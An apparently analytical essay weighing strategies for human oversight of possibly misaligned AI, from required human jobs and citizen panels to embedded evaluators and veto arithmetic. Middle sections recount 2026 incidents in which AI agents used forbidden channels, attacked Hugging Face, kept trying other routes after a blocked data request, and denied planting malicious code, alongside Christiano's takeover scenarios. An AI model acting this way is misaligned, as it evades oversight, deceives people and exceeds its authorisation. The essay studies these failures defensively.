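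The broad strategy depends less on this dispute than it might seem to, because it needs mass refusal to work sometimes but doesn't need peaceful refusal to work better than violence. Dozens of the campaigns in the data succeeded without arms. The advantage of nonviolence becomes uncertain after adjusting for participation, which may fit the theory if peaceful methods work by attracting more people, though the regression can't establish that they do.

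A more serious problem is that nonviolent resistance now succeeds less often. In the Epicenter interview *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth gave a success rate of about 50% over the century and 33% over the most recent eight years, using preliminary data up to 2017. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010. The two sources probably count different sets of movements, but both show that most recent movements failed. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth attributes the decline to both cleverer governments and changes in the movements themselves.

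Refusal also works better for some people than for others, so keeping everyone at work would not protect everyone equally. According to Inkstick's *The Limits of Non-Violence, Part I*, Devorah Manekin and Tamar Mitts found that nonviolent movements drawn from dominant ethnic groups were roughly 20% more likely to succeed than violent ones, but that this advantage disappeared for ethnic minorities. In their survey experiments, people saw the same peaceful protest as more violent when a minority staged it. *A Comment on Manekin & Mitts 2022* (Dollbaum, Dollbaum and Borbáth, 2023) checked the analysis and confirmed the general direction of the effects.

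All these campaigns faced governments that relied on human staff. They are good evidence that cooperation can matter, but we can't infer from them how much it would still matter in a country where AI did the work and controlled the police drones.

### Noticing harm and taking over the work

People in ordinary jobs may also notice harm that central overseers miss. Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account of local knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Arguing against central economic planning, he wrote that much useful knowledge concerns particular places and moments, and is lost when someone turns it into statistics for a planner. For instance, a case worker may know that the local cannery lays people off every February, so a family's January income is a poor guide to what it will earn in the following months.

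Suppose the automating country has 100 districts of equal size, and the welfare ministry's AI normally rejects 10% of applications. In one district it starts to reject 20%. The national rate rises only to 10.1%, which nobody in the capital will notice unless they look at each district separately. Staff in the local office, however, see rejections double. But a clever system could spread the same harm evenly, raising every district's rate from 10% to 10.1%. No case worker would notice that, and a central analyst with good records would have the better chance of catching it.

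Australia's Robodebt scheme shows both the value of local knowledge and its limits. From 2015 the government used an automated process to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. It spread a person's annual income evenly over every fortnight and compared the result with what the person had reported, so anyone with irregular work could appear to owe money they did not. Staff who had once checked such discrepancies by hand could see the mistake. The royal commission into the scheme (2023) heard from Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who had warned her superiors about it. The government kept relying on averaged income alone until November 2019. The staff who noticed the problem could not halt it, so a strategy of keeping humans in decisions throughout society would have to give people in ordinary jobs some power to suspend decisions.

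Keeping many people in practice also preserves a supply of workers who can take over when a system fails. In December 2015 attackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. According to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the training institute SANS and the electricity industry's information-sharing centre, the companies restored service within hours by sending crews to substations to operate the equipment by hand. A single official with the authority to disconnect a misaligned grid controller would need crews like these in every region at once.

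Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) extends the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. As *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* summarises it, people look inefficient next to AI, so institutions delegate more to it. People then lose the abilities they no longer use, which makes it increasingly hard for them to resist. The deskilling evidence from Polish clinics makes this loss of ability plausible, but it comes from a few doctors using one tool, so it is a weak guide to what would happen across a whole society.

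### Competition and empty participation

Employers that keep human staff for safety reasons may lose market share to employers that don't. Suppose human-staffed banks and automated banks each have half the market, and the automated ones grow 10% a year faster. The human-staffed banks would have 28% of the market after ten years and 13% after twenty, even if nobody decided that people should leave banking.

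A law that applies to every bank removes this disadvantage within a country, but the country still competes with others that have no such law, and the pressure is greatest in trade and war. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is fairly optimistic here, because few states and companies lead in AI and they would face the same problem repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. But these conditions help more with agreeing on how to train a few frontier models than with agreeing on how millions of firms should staff their offices. Jedlička expects the European Union to absorb job losses better than other places because of its tradition of labour protection. That might let Europe keep more people at work, but it would not help a country that chose otherwise.

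People can also keep their jobs but lose their influence over the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that teams of humans and AI will compete with human workers before fully autonomous AI does. If the assistants distort what their human teammates believe or value, and these teams still outperform everyone else, important work could drift away from human values even with a person in every post.

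Kulveit and colleagues doubt that more direct democracy would help if culture had drifted away from human interests, because people would vote for what that culture had taught them to want. They suggest tracking how much influence people still have, taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions and giving people AI delegates that represent their interests. They also say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. Their work therefore supports the broad strategy's account of the problem more than it supports the strategy itself.

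### Whether a required job gives its holder any leverage

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have influence because the system needs them. The hardest question for the broad strategy is whether laws can recreate that influence once the need is gone. If the law makes a bank employ loan officers it could do without, the bank needs them only to comply.

The loan officers would still have some leverage. If every loan requires a human signature, the bank loses business when the officers refuse to sign, however good its software is. But the bank can respond by replacing them, evading the law or lobbying to repeal it. The most that the officers can extract is therefore

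leverage = the smaller of *V* and *R*

where *V* is what the bank would lose from their refusal while the law stands, and *R* is what it would cost the bank to escape the refusal. Suppose a year without loans would cost the bank 50 million, and hiring people who will sign anything would cost 2 million. The officers' leverage is then worth 2 million. When the job required rare skill, replacing them was expensive. Now anyone who can hold a pen will do.

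Lawmakers can raise *R* by requiring qualifications, protecting officers from dismissal when they refuse, and letting courts cancel loans that nobody properly reviewed. The officers' leverage then comes from the state's willingness to enforce these rules rather than from the bank's need for their work. State enforcement is a real source of power, and minority rights and judicial independence have long relied on it. But it is only as reliable as the state, and the argument for the broad strategy began with the worry that an automated state would stop serving people.

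People can also protect others in particular cases without having leverage over the whole system. A case worker with a legal right to suspend the rejection of a family's application can protect that family for as long as the right exists, even if the ministry doesn't need her economically. Requiring human participation by law could therefore provide a good deal of protection against a misaligned AI system that had not yet gained control of the law, but much less against one that had.

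Firemen's jobs on American railways outlasted the need for them. Firemen shovelled coal on steam locomotives, which diesels made unnecessary. In 1937, when most American locomotives still ran on steam, the firemen's union won an agreement that kept them on most diesels anyway. The arrangement lasted until 1963, when Congress imposed arbitration and the arbitration board allowed the railways to eliminate about 90% of the firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. The rule had kept people in their jobs for a quarter of a century, which might be long enough to matter if the danger from misaligned AI is greatest during a transition.

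## The case for giving many people a share in a few critical decisions

The shared-authority strategy reserves only a few decisions for people, but lets no single person or office settle any of them. By contrast, the law kept railway firemen in their jobs but gave them little to decide. If one commander can order a military strike, an AI with hidden aims that is trying to bring one about has to deceive, bribe or frighten only that commander. If the commander, a minister and a parliamentary panel must all agree, it has to do this to all three, and they may have different information and different reasons to refuse.

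The strategy also leaves overseers time to think. The automating country could split its 12,000 overseers into 40 groups of 300, one for each critical decision. If each person works 1,700 hours a year, each group would have 510,000 hours a year for its decision. If the same 12,000 people had to approve everything, they would have two minutes per decision.

Sharing control could also protect more people than the small elite in Mohseni's example, because a wider coalition leaves fewer people outside it. But the coalition has leverage only if its members act together, which becomes harder as it grows.

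### Separate institutions that must all consent

In its strictest form, the strategy needs a law that forbids an action unless each of several named bodies approves. For the release of a new model, these could include the laboratory's board, which would know how its staff trained the model, and a regulator, which could compare it with rival laboratories' models. The bodies also need different interests. In *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), James Madison argued that officials resist encroachment by others only if they have both the legal means and a personal motive. A regulator whose staff hope to work for the laboratory would have the legal means to block a release but might lack the motive.

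Institutions can also divide a decision into parts. Mann (2026), in *Why AI Needs a Separation of Powers*, asks what happens when a single algorithm sets the rules for its own operation, carries them out and judges the results. If we apply the idea to AI development, one body would write the safety standard, the laboratory would build the model, and another body would decide whether it passes, so the laboratory could no longer approve its own model. But a single body would still be responsible for each part, so if the standard omits a danger, an honest examiner may pass a dangerous model.

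In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio made an early proposal for spreading control of AI among institutions. He called for a network of nonprofit laboratories in several democracies that would build AI to defend people against "rogue" AI, meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals. Governments would provide much of the money but would not control the laboratories. The laboratories would keep much of their research secret from the public but share it with one another, so that none got far ahead. If one of them created a rogue AI, or its country stopped being a democracy, the others would have similarly capable systems to counter it.

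Bengio presents this network of laboratories as a way to avoid a single point of failure. Unlike joint consent, it does not let the other laboratories stop one from making the first mistake. Adding laboratories can even make a first mistake more likely. If each of five has an independent 2% chance of creating a rogue AI, the chance that at least one does so is almost 10%. The network is safer only if the other four can usually contain the damage. Sharing research keeps the laboratories equally capable, but could also spread a flawed training method to all five. An umbrella organisation would set safety standards for the whole network, so an error in those standards would also reach every laboratory. The network would become shared authority in the full sense only if its rules required the other laboratories to approve each new model.

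### Randomly chosen citizens

A citizen panel works much like a jury. Organisers typically invite thousands of randomly chosen people, then draw a panel from those who accept so that it matches the population in age, sex, region and education. Members hear from experts who disagree, question them, talk in small groups and vote. Much of the protection comes from the random draw, since nobody knows who will serve and so nobody can cultivate a member years in advance. Most members also have no industry career to lose by refusing a release.

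No AI company appears to have given such a panel a binding vote on a release, but Anthropic has asked the public to help write rules for a model. In 2023, it and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, consulted about 1,000 American adults chosen to resemble the population. According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), participants used an online platform to submit 1,127 proposed principles for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers removed duplicate and irrelevant proposals, kept those with support across different opinion groups, and trained a model on them. That model did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and showed less bias across nine social categories.

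The project had little effect on Anthropic's products. According to its 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic added one principle from the project, which encourages respect for disability rights. The participants voted on statements without debating them, and Anthropic decided what to do with the result. The project shows that members of the public can write usable rules, but not that they could judge whether a particular model is safe to release.

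Ireland offers better evidence that a random panel can handle a grave question. Its Citizens' Assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended in 2017 that the country change its constitutional ban on most abortions, and 66% of voters approved a change the following year. But abortion is largely a question of values, on which most people can form a view. A panel deciding whether to release an AI model would also have to weigh technical evidence that only specialists could provide, so whoever prepared that evidence would have much of the power.

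### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with continuing access to its systems and staff, could supply some of this evidence. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026). He wanted them to verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess alignment both during training and in finished models. Altman said OpenAI would adopt the idea too (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

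Anthropic has since given inside access to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they can see roughly what the company's own risk assessors can, except customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it hides. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

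OpenAI announced a more limited programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has four assessors with different tasks:

- Apollo Research has six people and four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
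- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Altman had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. thezvi adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that no assessment covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, the first task on Amodei's list. Apollo may publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. OpenAI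 replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Outsiders can find problems that a company has missed. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's system for monitoring misaligned agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

But these evaluators have gained only the right to examine and publish, so a company could still release a model they had warned against. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but it concedes, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, that the comparison is imperfect. American bank regulators can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, and they have more staff. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers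 employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time just keeping up with its documents.

Evaluators who can only publish their findings can alert people to a problem, but someone else has to refuse or halt the action. A law could give evaluators a share in the decision by making their consent a condition of release. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require developers to engage at least one independent evaluator, which is a much weaker requirement than obtaining the evaluator's consent.

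### Whether evaluators from one small circle are separate

Several evaluators may provide less protection if they all come from the same small profession. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Apollo had already done joint research with OpenAI before becoming an assessor there. These links don't show that anyone is biased, but people who read the same research and use similar tests may overlook the same danger.

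Another problem is that evaluators can depend on the companies they assess for money or access. METR's *Featured Research* states that the organisation takes no payment for this work, but AI companies provide the access and computing credits it needs. Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, has closer ties to the company it assesses. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

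The companies also choose their own evaluators and negotiate the terms. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

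An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows why the choice of evaluator matters. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied factories that had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and spot-checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, and the factories polluted less. A regulator could assign AI evaluators in the same way. Spot checks would be harder, because nobody has an instrument for detecting an AI's hidden aims comparable to those that measure a chimney's emissions.

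Random assignment helps with conflicts of interest, but not with shared blind spots. Defenders of the present evaluators can reply that the work requires rare skills. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's conditions is the ability to recognise when an evaluation has failed, for instance because a model is only pretending to be aligned. Few people can do this, so some overlap in background is hard to avoid. This overlap would matter less if the other bodies had their own evidence. But if the board, the regulator and the citizen panel all rely on METR's report, they all depend on the same judgement when they give their consent.

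### Delay, deadlock and responsibility

Sharing authority takes time. In Ireland, more than a year and a half passed between the assembly's first meeting and the referendum. That delay may be acceptable for changing a constitution, but an AI copying itself out of a data centre could finish before anyone had assembled a panel of 300.

Bengio partly answers this by saying that dictators may act faster but also tend to make bad decisions with too much confidence. This is persuasive for decisions that can wait, such as most releases. In an emergency, a better answer is to use different rules for starting and stopping. All the bodies must agree before a dangerous action begins, but any one of them can halt it. A regulator might disconnect a model at once, for example, with the halt expiring after a week unless the other bodies renewed it. French law has a similar rule for states of emergency,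 which the government can declare by itself but only parliament can extend beyond twelve days.

This works only when stopping is the safer course. Switching off a model that runs hospitals could kill people, and sometimes the urgent action is to deploy something new. Bengio expects that using his defensive AI may require several governments to cooperate, so one hesitant government could delay its use during an attack.

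A veto can also protect a misaligned system that is already in place. In the old Polish-Lithuanian parliament, a single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. About a third of its sessions between 1573 and 1763 produced no laws, and foreign powers bribed deputies to keep the state weak. Similarly, if replacing the ministries' AI required unanimous consent, the AI could block its replacement by winning over just one party. Letting two bodies out of three approve the replacement would prevent this, but if the same rule governed releases, two captured bodies could overrule the third.

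Sharing a decision may also make each person less careful. In an experiment Darley and Latané published in 1968, students heard over an intercom what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% reported it before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Officials have a formal duty to act, whereas the students were caught by surprise, but a regulator might still approve a model because it assumes the board has checked it. The usual remedy is to give each body its own question to answer and publish its reasons under the names of the people who decided. For example, the board could certify that the training records are complete, and the regulator could certify that it has repeated the most important tests itself.

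## Whether a misaligned AI would do its harm through a few decisions or many

A commander who can refuse a strike, or a panel of 300 that must consent to one, protects people only from harm that requires the strike. If a misaligned AI can do as much damage without any decision reserved for humans, guarding those decisions well makes little difference. The concentrated and shared-authority strategies therefore both assume that serious harm requires decisions that people can identify in advance. The broad strategy relies much less on this assumption.

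A formula shows how much depends on the assumption. Let *H* be the expected harm without human roles, *f* the share of *H* that would pass through the decisions reserved for humans, *s* the share of that harm which the people making them would stop, and *d* the share of the stopped harm that the AI would then cause by another route.

protection = *H* × *f* × *s* × (1 − *d*)

In the automating country, *H* was 20 units. If four fifths of the harm would pass through the 40 critical decisions and the people there stop three quarters of it, they provide 12 units of protection. If the AI finds other ways to do half of the harm they stopped, that falls to 6. If only a fifth of the harm would pass through those decisions, even perfect officials can't provide more than 4. Nobody has measured *f* or *d*, and much of the disagreement over the strategies is about how large they are.

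### Slow drift and sudden breakdown

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes two ways AI could go badly wrong if nobody has worked out how to make AI systems try to do what their operators want.

The first scenario is a slow drift. Machine learning works best on goals that people can measure quickly, and these often differ from what people care about. Reducing reported crime, for example, is easier than preventing crime. Christiano imagines police systems that reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding failures, and AI advisers that falsely persuade investors their money is changing the world. For a while people notice such problems and improve the measures. Eventually that work also becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so people leave it to machines. Christiano doubts that there will be "any discrete point where consensus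 recognizes" that things have gone wrong. The result resembles the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but here the AI systems also pursue the wrong goals.

The concentrated strategy does badly in this scenario. An interior minister who sees complaints fall by 40% has no reason to refuse anything. The officer at the front desk, who watches the system turn people away, is better placed to notice the problem. But Christiano does not expect noticing to be enough. Many people would vaguely sense that something was wrong, but their demands for reform would mostly be badly directed, and countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. People would also be getting richer for a time, so informed observers could honestly disagree about whether there was a problem. The scenario is a good argument for keeping people where they can compare the measure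 with the facts, but a weaker one for expecting those people to prevail.

The second scenario ends in a sudden breakdown. Training might produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would score well, because performing well is a good way to obtain influence. Giving more power to systems that seem trustworthy would only reward seeming trustworthy. At first these systems would make themselves useful. Then, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack, some automated systems would fail and cause others to fail. Once people could no longer recover from a joint failure, the influence-seeking systems would have no reason to keep behaving well. There might be no visible disaster, and Christiano suggests that military leaders might issue an order one day and find that nothing happens.

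Most of the damage in this scenario happens before the kind of critical decision that the concentrated strategy is designed to protect. By the time the general issues the order, he has authority in name only. The systems have already gained their influence through thousands of ordinary purchases and deployments, none of which looked critical. Christiano finds it hard to see how people could withstand such a breakdown without a large and possibly very expensive effort to depend less on machines. Such an effort would be closer to the broad strategy than to the concentrated one.

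He does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, though he thinks it very plausible that it would do so by default. One reason for hope is that developers modify successful systems gradually, so they might get a system that does roughly the right thing before any system is sophisticated enough to fake doing so.

The answer also depends on how fast AI progresses. Both scenarios assume that many organisations are using AI. If progress is much faster, Christiano expects basically the same problems to occur inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world. A few people, such as those who can end a training run or limit what a model can access, would then make the important decisions. So someone who expects very fast progress has more reason to favour the concentrated strategy, although those few people would also have less time to decide.

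### Whether anyone can name the critical points in advance

Some critical decisions are easy to identify, such as ordering a missile launch or deploying a new model. It is harder to know whether a list of such decisions covers most of the danger.

The nearest evidence comes from a survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. They could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. Across most of the risks, the experts picked information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. National security has a chain of command in which some officials can refuse orders. Finance has some similar posts, such as the official who approves a large transfer. The information sector has no obvious equivalent, because harm there could come from millions of slightly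 misleading answers that no official approves.

The experts also expected the danger to come from many sources. Even assuming practical precautions, they put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 5% for each of the 24 risks. A catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues stress that these figures summarise beliefs. Many of the risks also have nothing to do with misaligned AI. Even so, the figures don't support the hope that a short list would cover nearly everything.

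An earlier step can also settle a decision that is officially treated as critical. For example, an error in AI-assisted military intelligence can put the wrong building on a target list. Having a human give the final approval then protects people only if that human can detect the error.

Other critical points are thresholds that nobody decides to cross. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared delegating work to AI with hiring 100 billion employees. Past some point, he argued, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the system they had created could stop them from changing course. Suppose the welfare ministry automates 1% of its original posts each month, and could manage without AI as long as at least 40% of its staff remained. It would lose that ability in the 61st month, through a decision that looks exactly like the one it took the month before.

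Defenders of the concentrated strategy answer that Parliament could cap the share of posts that the ministry may automate, and let only people decide whether to raise the cap. That would turn a gradual change into a single decision that somebody has to make openly. But Parliament would need to know roughly where the threshold lies and how many people can actually still do the work without AI, which it couldn't learn just by counting job titles.

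### Whether critical points move once people guard them

Guarding one decision may just lead an AI to do its harm elsewhere. Christiano expects influence-seeking systems to find more ways to gain influence as the world becomes more complex. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from one route to catastrophe, but that any claim about the overall risk requires examining the other routes too.

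Two events in 2026 show this happening on a small scale. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It failed, then got into a statistics portal run by another agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In early July, OpenAI's security staff shut out agents that had been misusing an internal service, and rebuilt the service. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents regained internet access on 8 July, the same day the service was rebuilt.

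Neither case seems to have involved a long-term plan. The agents were trying to finish tasks, and when one approach failed they tried another. An AI may therefore be able to get around a guarded decision through persistence alone, without a hidden strategy.

Still, guarding the easiest route is useful if the others are slower, more visible or less destructive. An AI that cannot launch a strike might have to mislead thousands of officials instead, and any of them could raise the alarm. In the formula, *d* is probably close to 1 for data that many agencies hold, and much lower for nuclear weapons.

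### Who noticed and who stopped the agents of 2026

In late May, weeks before the July attack on Hugging Face, a team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages through a channel it was not supposed to use, along with cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not realise how significant what the team had seen was, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

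The main intrusion into Hugging Face's systems began on Saturday 11 July. About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses an AI model to sort real security signals from noise, detected the intrusion, and its staff removed the attackers. The staff also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. Hugging Face did not know which model had carried out the attack when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. OpenAI received a security alert on 19 July and traced the attack to its own agents the next day.

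It is not entirely clear who ended the attack. Hugging Face evicted the agents from its systems, but METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR could not explain why so many stopped at once. Other agents turned back to OpenAI's network and kept working there until 19 July, when the company began shutting down the runs.

OpenAI believes that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company had such monitors at the time but did not use them on these tests. If OpenAI is right, better monitoring in one place would have helped more than adding people elsewhere. But OpenAI improved the monitors it used to review the incident after learning what had happened, so their performance in that review is little evidence of how well they would catch something new.

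Nobody noticed the Australian breach when it happened. The agent got into the Medicare portal on 19 June, and OpenAI's security staff had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs. On 10 September they emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Agency staff found the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also ask why government systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had kept its access or seen patient records, so by then there was probably nothing left to halt, and the agency's remaining task was to fix the weakness.

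The third case involved an ordinary software developer. In late July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a security exercise 122 times. In 10 of these runs, AISI found, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. It warns against counting them as 19 separate breaches, since a single agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took most of them. That agent spent 34 hours trying to get harmful code into a real open-source project, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and tried again, but the maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, rejected the change.

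AISI's own security monitoring also raised an alert, and its staff ended the exercise within about an hour (iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*). The institute has found no real-world harm.

The maintainer held a human decision role in the strict sense, since the code could not enter the project without his approval. Yet no government listing its 40 most critical decisions would have included his. The agent chose the project because it wrongly connected the project with the exercise. If the maintainer had accepted the code, it would have reached anyone who later downloaded the software's installers. His role became critical for a day or two, which nobody could have predicted. This is the best evidence in the three cases for keeping people in ordinary decisions.

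Some decisions by OpenAI's leadership had much wider effects. After the July attack, the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run while it tested its safeguards. It says this caused significant cost and delay. In September it also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI does not name the people who ordered the training pause in its account of it, but no maintainer or case worker could have ordered it.

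### Whether noticing was dispersed and stopping concentrated

| Event | Who noticed | How long it took | Who stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchanging messages inside OpenAI | One internal team | About two weeks from the first message | Security staff in July, for a few days |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face | The victim's AI-assisted monitoring | Two to five days | The victim's staff, on its own systems |
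| Agents' return to OpenAI's network | OpenAI's security monitoring | Six days | OpenAI, by ending the runs |
| Access to the Medicare portal | OpenAI's review of past runs | Up to 54 days, then 29 more to tell Australia | Apparently nobody |
| Harmful code sent to an open-source project | A bystander | Within 34 hours | The project's maintainer |
| AISI's exercise as a whole | AISI's security monitoring | Up to about three days | AISI's staff |
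| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeding its authorised scope | OpenAI's own testing | Before release | OpenAI's leadership |

These events only partly support a compromise in which many people watch for problems and a few can stop them. The internal team in May, the company under attack and the bystander all noticed problems. But central monitoring or testing caught the problem in the other four rows, and no case worker could have found the Medicare breach by searching through OpenAI's records. The ability to stop things wasn't entirely limited to a few either, because Hugging Face's staff and the maintainer both stopped something without asking anyone at an AI company.

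The difference between protecting a target and stopping the agents explains the cases better, though this is a tentative reading of three incidents and a few company decisions. People at the target could protect it, but only the organisation running the agents could shut them down. Hugging Face's staff could clear their own systems, but that didn't stop the agents at work inside OpenAI. Similarly, if a misaligned model were running in every ministry, a case worker could protect one family, but the harm would continue in every other office until someone withdrew the model. On this reading, having more people in one role can't fully replace having people in the other.

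Long delays also occurred after someone had noticed a problem. The team that saw the first signs in May worked for the same company as the people who could have ended the runs, yet nobody acted on the wider problem until July. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least four weeks before telling the Australian government. A rule about whom to tell, and how soon, might have shortened these delays, but more observers would not have. Saeri and colleagues' experts saw a similar gap in AI risk generally, judging users and the public most vulnerable, and developers and governments most responsible for acting.

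OpenAI has since given staff lower in the hierarchy some authority to stop activity. When its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, the staff who receive it are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company eventually aims for severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically. This would be faster than any person, but it would take the decision away from a person and make the outcome depend on how well the monitor works.

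### Harm that leaves no incident to detect

These cases are a biased sample because people can only study the incidents they detect. Suppose agents cause 100 incidents, half of them noisy and half quiet, and investigators find four in five of the noisy ones but only one in 25 of the quiet ones. They will record 40 noisy incidents and 2 quiet ones, so quiet incidents will seem to be about 5% of the total instead of half.

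The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies and wants them to log such incidents systematically. AISI has searched about 40,000 transcripts of its past tests, and OpenAI has searched its own records. Searches like these reduce the bias, but they mostly find the kinds of behaviour that somebody thought to look for.

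The agents were also working in unusual conditions. AISI tested Mythos 5 with some of its safeguards switched off, and OpenAI had left out protections that it uses in its products. In a later test, OpenAI found that its normal ChatGPT set-up could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test rather than running a government ministry, and many were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. Of the tasks they discussed with one another, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

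A system like those in Christiano's second scenario, by contrast, would give people little reason for suspicion until they could no longer recover, so it might never appear in a record of incidents. OpenAI calls the July attack a warning shot, and Christiano thought people might not respond properly until they had one. But he also warned that if people get good at catching small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones to alert them to the larger danger. A few years without incidents would therefore be weak evidence of safety.

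Slow drift might not produce any incidents. To find it, researchers would have to compare what automated systems report with independent evidence over many years. For example, they could check whether official complaints about the police fall while public surveys show as many grievances as before. Somebody outside the automated systems would have to keep running those surveys.

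## How the number and arrangement of human checks changes the risk

In the protection formula, *s* is the share of harm that people stop when it passes through their decisions. It depends as much on the rule that combines their decisions as on how reliable each person is. Three people protect against far more harm if any one of them can block an action than if any one of them can approve it alone. The error rates in the examples here are invented for illustration, and only figures attributed to a named source are measurements or estimates from data.

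### Vetoes, majorities and separate posts

Suppose a misaligned AI proposes a harmful act, and each person who reviews it wrongly lets it pass with probability 0.28. Suppose also that people err independently, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. If one person decides, 28% of harmful acts get through. If three people each have a veto, all three must err before the act goes ahead:

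0.28³ ≈ 0.022

If five people vote and the majority decides, the act passes when at least three of them err. Adding the chances of exactly three, four and five errors gives

10 × 0.28³ × 0.72² + 5 × 0.28⁴ × 0.72 + 0.28⁵ ≈ 0.138

Five voters therefore let through about six times as many harmful acts as three people with vetoes.

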